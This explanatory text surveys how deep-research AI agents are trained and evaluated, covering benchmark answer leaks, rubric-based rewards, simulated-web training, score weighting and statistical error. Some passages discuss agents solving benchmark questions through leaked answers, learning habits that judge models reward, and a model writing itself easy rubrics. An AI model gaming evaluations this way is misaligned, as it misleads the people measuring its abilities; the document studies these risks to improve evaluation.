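Developers can block sites known to contain test answers and check trajectories for leaks afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points.

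Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the 11 flagged answers were still correct on the second run, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. In both cases, the second run gives a fairer estimate than assuming every flagged answer depended on the leak. However, it also gives the model another chance at a difficult question. The corrections are small, but they cover only the leaks that the improved detector caught.

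Blocklists can't cover every site. The medical answers turned up on exam-preparation sites and forums as well as on the sites that host benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend isolated collections, published trajectories and restricted access to test questions. However, outsiders can't check a private test's tasks and rubrics for mistakes.

### Answers that models already know

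Even with every leak blocked, a model may know the answer before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six recent models, given no tools and four attempts per question, answered between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp's questions correctly at least once. BrowseComp was too hard for the models available when it was released, so it has become easier even though its questions haven't changed. Some models may have seen the questions in training, but they could also have learned the facts from other sources.

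The researchers then let the models search the BrowseComp-Plus collection after removing every page that supported an answer. The models got an average of 6% right, compared with 26% without any tools. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. Caution could also explain some of the fall, since a good researcher might drop an answer that no source supports. Counting wrong answers and missing answers separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

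Other evidence supports the researchers' view. More than half of the models' queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, and when the models retrieved a supporting page, they used it less than a third of the time.

*LiveBrowseComp* replaces the old questions with 335 new ones. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test, such as a sports result, an earthquake or a software flaw. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. Human searchers needed similar effort on both tests, which is good evidence that the new questions aren't simply harder.

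A model trained next year may already know the answers to questions that are new today. Report benchmarks have a similar problem, because an agent can write about, say, Japan's population from memory and then look for pages to cite. This is harder when the report must cover developments up to the day of the test.

### Using rubrics as rewards

Many developers now train research agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. A rubric can supply the scores used to compare the attempts.

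Mei and colleagues first have a model research each training task to find out what a good answer needs. It collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns them into yes/no criteria. The model being trained writes four answers to each task, and a judge model marks them. An answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. Training then compares the four:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

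Suppose four reports on the Japan task meet 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the criteria. The average is 45% and the standard deviation is about 13 points, so the advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Training makes the choices behind the first two reports more likely and those behind the last two less likely.

The resulting model beat the best comparable one by 3.8 points on ResearchQA and 3.2 points on DeepResearch Bench. It used only 1,000 tasks for this stage of training, while the models it beat used between 16,000 and 90,000 training examples.

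With this method, every step in an attempt shares the same advantage. If the attempt that produced the best report included ten useless searches, the training encourages those searches too. *Dr.Credit* describes a way to reward each step separately. It keeps a record of the support found so far for each criterion, and when the agent opens a page, a judge model scores how much new support the page adds. A page with a population projection earns credit, but a second page with the same projection earns none. A page on clothing expenditure earns credit under another criterion. A search earns credit if it leads to a useful page or returns useful snippets. The training scales this credit in the same way as the report's reward and adds it to the report's advantage.

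The table compares versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The validation tasks come from the same source as the training tasks.

| Training | Validation tasks | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 59.3 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| Reward for the report | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Reward for the report and each step | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 61.7 |

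Rewarding the steps raised scores on all four tests, by 3.5 points on average. One of the tests, ResearchRubrics, uses human-written criteria, so the model learned more than how to satisfy the rubrics it trained on.

### Better research or a better score?

All four tests use judge models, and an agent could raise its score on all of them by learning habits that judges reward. It might mention every likely subtopic in a sentence or two, or use headings and bullet points, which several judges score higher. Better results on a new rubric don't rule this out if the new judge has the same weaknesses as the old one.

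*Dr.Credit*'s small model averaged 61.7 across four tests, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools at 60.2. That lead comes entirely from ResearchQA, where the small model scored 79.8 and Claude scored 72.9. Claude's average on the other three tests was slightly higher. The overall lead is therefore only weak evidence that the small model does better research than Claude. It also doesn't prove that the model has learned to please the judge, because a small model trained for one job can be very good at it.

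A fairly easy test would be to hide half of each task's criteria during training. If scores rose much more on the visible criteria than on the hidden ones, the agent would have learned more about what the rubric rewards than about how to cover the subject. Researchers could also measure things the reward leaves out, such as fabrication and misattribution. When Wu's report writer made reports much more faithful to their sources, their overall quality scores barely changed, so training could plausibly raise those scores while making reports less faithful. It would also help to have people compare reports from before and after training without knowing which were which.

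*Dr.Credit* offers some protection by rewarding individual steps, because the agent gets a reward for opening a page only if the page contains useful evidence. These rewards don't ensure that the final report states the evidence correctly or cites the right page.

Mei and colleagues also had the model being trained write its own rubrics, which creates a risk that it will set itself easy criteria. Multiple-choice tests are a useful check because their scores don't depend on a judge's taste. After one round, the model scored 57.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was higher than with rubrics from GPT-5. Its performance on research tasks fell at first, then recovered over the next two rounds. The model therefore learned something real from its own rubrics, but GPQA tests scientific reasoning, so the score is little evidence of whether its reports improved.

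### Training in a simulated web

Training on the live web is slow and expensive because a single attempt can require hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues instead train agents on a stored collection. A research agent explores a set of documents and writes questions based on them, and a way to check the answers. The system then predicts what searches an agent would try and downloads the matching web pages once. All later searches use the stored pages.

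The team built three such environments, for general web search, finance and science, and tested the trained agents on the live web.

| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Cost of search during training | Average wait for searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulated environments | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

The agents trained in simulation did at least as well on the live web as those trained there. Their 2.8-point lead may be chance, but the result matters because some earlier work had found that agents trained on stored pages did worse on the real web. Agents trained with a weaker search tool also searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web. In BrowseComp-Plus, a better search tool raised the test score, so the best tool for testing an agent may not be the best for training it.

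Testing on the live web also shows that the agents hadn't just learned the quirks of their simulated environments. Leaked answers could still have helped, since a more persistent agent may find more of them. Comparing how often the agents opened pages with leaked answers before and after training would show whether this explains any of the gain.

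## Combining the separate scores into a ranking

An agent can get better at one part of the job and worse at another. In the tests for *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised its reports. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reviewed and rewrote its own work, 68% of its reports had no citations. Anyone who combines the scores into a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give citations relative to writing quality.

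### How much depends on the weights

Du and colleagues published these scores for three agents in 2025:

| Agent | Report quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy (FACT) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.9 | 81.4 |
| Perplexity | 42.3 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI | 47.0 | 78.0 |

Gemini beats OpenAI on both measures, so it stays ahead of OpenAI whatever the weights. Its position against Perplexity depends on w, the share of the weight that goes to citation accuracy:

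total = (1 − w) × quality + w × citation accuracy

Gemini scores 6.6 points higher than Perplexity on quality and 8.8 points lower on citations. If citations have weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the two totals are equal when 6.6 × (1 − w) = 8.8 × w, which gives a w of about 43%. Gemini leads when citations have less weight than that, and Perplexity leads when they have more.

The 43% crossover is arbitrary because the two scales aren't comparable. RACE scores bunch around 50, while citation accuracy can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. If we instead express quality as a percentage of the reference's mark, Gemini gets about 96 and Perplexity about 73. The crossover then moves to 72%, even though the reports and the judge's verdicts haven't changed. The example shows only how much the ranking depends on the weights, and doesn't establish which agent is better.

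Even a score with a small weight can decide first place. On Meituan's in-house benchmark, its own agent and ChatGPT's tied on content at 87.1. Meituan's agent scored higher on analysis (70.7 to 66.6) but lower on presentation (53.0 to 74.6), and ChatGPT won overall, 76.6 to 76.0. The published totals fit weights of 4 for content, 4 for analysis and 1 for presentation, which makes presentation 11% of the total. If it had counted for less than about 9%, Meituan's agent would have won.

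Other rankings hardly depend on the weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use financial tools, ranked 13 models on nine measures, then recalculated the ranking with each measure left out in turn. The lowest Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.974, meaning one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. This happens when the same models do well on most measures. Any benchmark with several scores could publish the same check.

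### Averages, products and minimum standards

A weighted average lets a high score make up for a low one. With equal weights, scores of 90 and 30 have the same average as 60 and 60. Multiplying the scores favors balance, since 0.9 × 0.3 is 0.27 and 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. A third method sets a minimum for one score and ranks the agents that meet it by another.

| Rule | Gemini | Perplexity | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
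| Average with equal weights | 65.2 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| Product, on a scale of 100 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| Quality, if citation accuracy is at least 80% | 48.9 | 42.3 | Excluded |
| Quality, if citation accuracy is at least 85% | Excluded | 42.3 | Excluded |

Perplexity ranks higher when the quality and citation accuracy scores are averaged, but Gemini ranks higher when they are multiplied. The ranking by product depends on percentage differences, and Gemini's quality score is 16% higher than Perplexity's, while Perplexity's citation accuracy is 11% higher than Gemini's. Doubling every quality score would therefore not change this ranking. Multiplying still involves a value judgment, because it treats a 10% gain in quality as equal to a 10% gain in citation accuracy.

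A minimum standard makes sense for failures that good writing can't make up for, such as invented data in the consulting benchmark. But a small difference near the cutoff can decide whether a system passes. Gemini exceeds the 80% standard by only 1.4 points.

A score should also be included in the total only if a higher score means a better report. Shi and colleagues warn that duplicate and low-quality sources can raise FACT's count of effective citations without making a report more informative. If that count were part of the total, agents could rank higher by adding such sources.

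Using only each agent's rank on each part avoids the problem of different scales, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose agents A, B and C place in that order on quality, in the order B, C, A on citations, and in the order C, A, B on planning. A beats B on two of the three parts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no agent beats both of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies to benchmarks a theorem from voting theory that no method of combining rankings can have every desirable property for every possible set of rankings. It also identifies patterns in the rankings that make majority comparisons work, and offers a way to test a benchmark for them. Ranks also discard the size of each lead, so a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of twenty.

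Publishing the scores separately lets readers choose how to weight them, though sometimes most weightings give the same ranking. On ReportBench, Li and colleagues found OpenAI's agent ahead of Gemini's on source precision, support for cited statements and accuracy of uncited statements. Gemini's agent led only on source recall, by 0.3 points, and would rank first only if recall received more than 90% of the weight.

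### Quality, focus and sources in one formula

*DR. BENCH* (2025), which is separate from both DRBench and DRBench Pro, has 214 tasks and combines three parts by multiplying them:

score = 100 × quality × (1 − drift) × source bonus

Quality is the average of two rubric scores, one from task-specific criteria and one from 48 criteria that apply to any report. Drift measures how far the report strays from the topic. For each task, experts choose five keywords that a good report should use and five that suggest it is off topic, such as "women" in a report on men's football. The drift score depends on how often the keywords appear and how relevant a judge model finds them. Missing keywords make up 70% of the score and off-topic ones 30%.

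The source bonus is:

bonus = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × F + 0.3 × H)

F is the share of the experts' recommended pages that the report cites. H is roughly the share of the report's citations that go to other pages on the same websites. The bonus ranges from 1 to 1.2, so the highest possible score is 120.

Suppose a polished report has a quality of 0.90 and a drift of 0.20 but cites only anonymous blogs. It gets no bonus and scores 72. A second report has the same drift, a quality of 0.80 and much better sources. With a bonus of 1.038, the highest average among the 13 systems tested, it scores 66. Some of the general criteria cover citations and sources, so the first report may have lost a few points there. Otherwise, the only penalty for its bad sources is missing a small bonus. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the cited pages support the claims.

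Focus has a much larger effect. Kimi K2 had the highest quality, 0.67, but came fourth overall. Qwen's agent came first with a quality of 0.63, mainly because its focus factor (1 − drift) was 0.52 and Kimi's was 0.47. Kimi also used only about 2,100 tokens per task, compared with Qwen's 9,300. A short report has less room to repeat the keywords, so some of Kimi's apparent drift may be due to the length of its reports. Counting keywords per thousand words would help show how much.

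### Breadth and depth

*DRBench Pro* combines two measures of how well a report covers its subject. A language model starts from a Wikipedia page, such as the one on the Cray-1 computer, and follows links up to three steps away to build a tree. Each link in the tree becomes a yes/no criterion for whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. Each of the 144 tasks has ten main branches and about 306 criteria.

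For a link with nothing below it, breadth and depth are both 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not. For any other link, x is 1 or 0 in the same way, and:

breadth = 0.6 × x + 0.4 × average breadth of the links directly below

depth = 0.25 × x + 0.75 × d × c

Here d is a weighted average of the depths directly below. The best link counts most, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. The factor c is 1 if the report covers the current link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in a chain reduces the credit for what lies beyond it. The task's breadth is the plain average over the main branches, and its depth is an average weighted toward the best ones. Overall coverage is √(breadth × depth).

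Suppose the Japan task had just two branches, housing and transport, each a chain of three links. Two reports each cover three of the six links:

| Links covered | Simple coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three on housing, none on transport | 50% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| First two on housing, first on transport | 50% | 72% | 38% | 52% |

Unlike simple coverage, the separate measures can distinguish the reports, but a user who needs figures for both markets would probably prefer the second one despite its lower total.

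To test the measures, three experts rated 72 reports from six agents on 12 tasks. The overall measure had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.60 for simple coverage. Simple coverage mostly counts remote details, because 80% of the criteria are three links from the starting page. Giving each of the three levels equal weight is a much simpler rule than the overall measure, and it raises the correlation to 0.72, about half of the improvement. The experts also rated breadth and depth, which may have led them to think about overall quality in those terms.

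The two measures can rank agents very differently. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research came third of 16 on depth and eleventh on breadth. Claude Opus 5 came first on both and scored 57.0% overall, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. An earlier Claude model had built the benchmark, so the team had Kimi K2.6 build another version and tested four models on ten tasks. Claude still led, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. None of these scores depend on whether a report's citations are accurate.

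### How large a lead has to be

An agent's average also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. If its scores have a standard deviation of 15 points from task to task, the standard error of its average over 100 tasks is 15 ÷ √100, or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side. If Gemini's citation accuracy in the first example were 1.5 points higher or lower, its crossover with Perplexity would be at a weight of 48% or 39% instead of 43%.

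*DRBench Pro* measured the error that comes from testing on fewer tasks. It scored three agents on 720 tasks, then repeatedly drew smaller samples of those tasks. With 144 tasks, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. They were within 2 points of the full result 97% of the time, compared with 75% for samples of 72 tasks.

Comparing agents task by task gives a more precise result because some tasks are hard for everyone. If both agents do badly on the Japan task, it lowers both averages but says little about which agent is better. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

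standard error of the lead = standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √number of tasks

The table assumes 100 tasks, a standard deviation of 15 points in each agent's scores and a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' scores. The last row also assumes that 38% of the variance in each agent's scores comes from differences between runs.

| Comparison | Standard error of the lead | 95% margin |
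|---|---|---|
| Treating the two averages as unrelated | 2.1 | ±4.2 |
| Task by task, one run each | 1.3 | ±2.6 |
| Task by task, four runs each | 0.7 | ±1.4 |

A 3-point lead could easily be due to chance by the first method but not by the second. Both methods use the same scores, so the second is more precise without requiring any more data.

Real leads are often much smaller, like Meituan's 0.3 points over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench. Neighboring systems in the top six on the official leaderboard in September were 0.2 to 0.7 points apart. RACE scores probably vary less than 15 points from task to task. But even if the difference between two agents' scores on each task had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the margin of error over 100 tasks would be about 1 point. It would take more than 1,000 tasks to be confident of a 0.3-point lead.

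### Why one run isn't enough

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 38% in the table. It reports results from running OpenAI's o4-mini deep-research agent eight times on each GAIA question. Differences between questions accounted for about 62% of the variance, and the rest came from the agent succeeding on some runs and failing on others on the same question. The answers were short and marked right or wrong, so the share may be different for reports.

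For n tasks with T runs each, they give:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks ÷ n) + (variance between runs ÷ (n × T))

Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second, so with a fixed budget it is better to add tasks first. Once a benchmark has used all its tasks, more runs are the only way to reduce the error. They help most in task-by-task comparisons, where much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

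Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study of coding agents on 500 tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement took about 36.

Judges also add variation to the scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use visual tools, rerunning two agents three times gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, while regrading fixed trajectories gave 0.95 and 0.8. Repeating only the grading uses fewer resources but doesn't measure how much the agent varies between runs.

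Repeated runs and criteria shouldn't count as independent evidence. Treating eight runs of 165 questions as 1,320 separate results would give o4-mini's 40% score a standard error of 1.3 points, but allowing for the repeated questions raises it to about 3.1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a published error of 1.5 points is too small by that much, the real one is between 2.5 and 3.8 points.

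*DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in research reports, uses a good method to estimate the uncertainty in score differences. It resamples whole reports, because claims in the same report are related, and compares methods on the same sample. One improvement of 4.9 points had a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The interval is wide because the test set has only 15 reports.

Such intervals are still uncommon. The main results tables for DeepResearch Bench, *DR. BENCH* and *DRBench Pro* have none. Meituan notes that intervals from resampling questions leave out the variation from rerunning the agent or the judge. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing, for each pair of models, the difference between their scores, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. Readers could then check whether a lead is larger than its likely error.

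### When cost and time belong in the comparison

Cost matters when an agent can get a better score by searching longer, or by writing several reports and choosing the best. It matters much less to someone who needs the best available report and will pay any price. Meituan compared commercial agents, each with its own tools and budget, so its results measure product quality, not value for money.

Dividing an agent's score by its cost can be misleading. *DR. BENCH* reports points per token, and GPT-4o with search came first on that measure because it used very few tokens, although it was ninth of 13 on the overall score. A report that uses few tokens but misses the point may be useless. It is safer to compare agents within a fixed budget or to show cost beside the score. For example, OpenAI's o3 agent used about 25,000 tokens per task and scored 32.9, while Perplexity's used 8,300 and scored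 33.5. Prices would be a better guide than token counts, since companies charge different amounts per token.

Waiting time works best as a limit. If a user needs a report within ten minutes, an agent that takes an hour is no use, but finishing in two minutes instead of four may not matter.

Longer reports also take more time to read. On *DRBench Pro*, Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 words and covered more than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research in 9,000. *DRBench Pro* also tested seven models on 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words per report. Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%, and it lost first place to GLM 5.2, which scored 44.3%. GLM's reports averaged nearly 1,500 words and Qwen's about 1,200, so a strict limit might have changed the order again.
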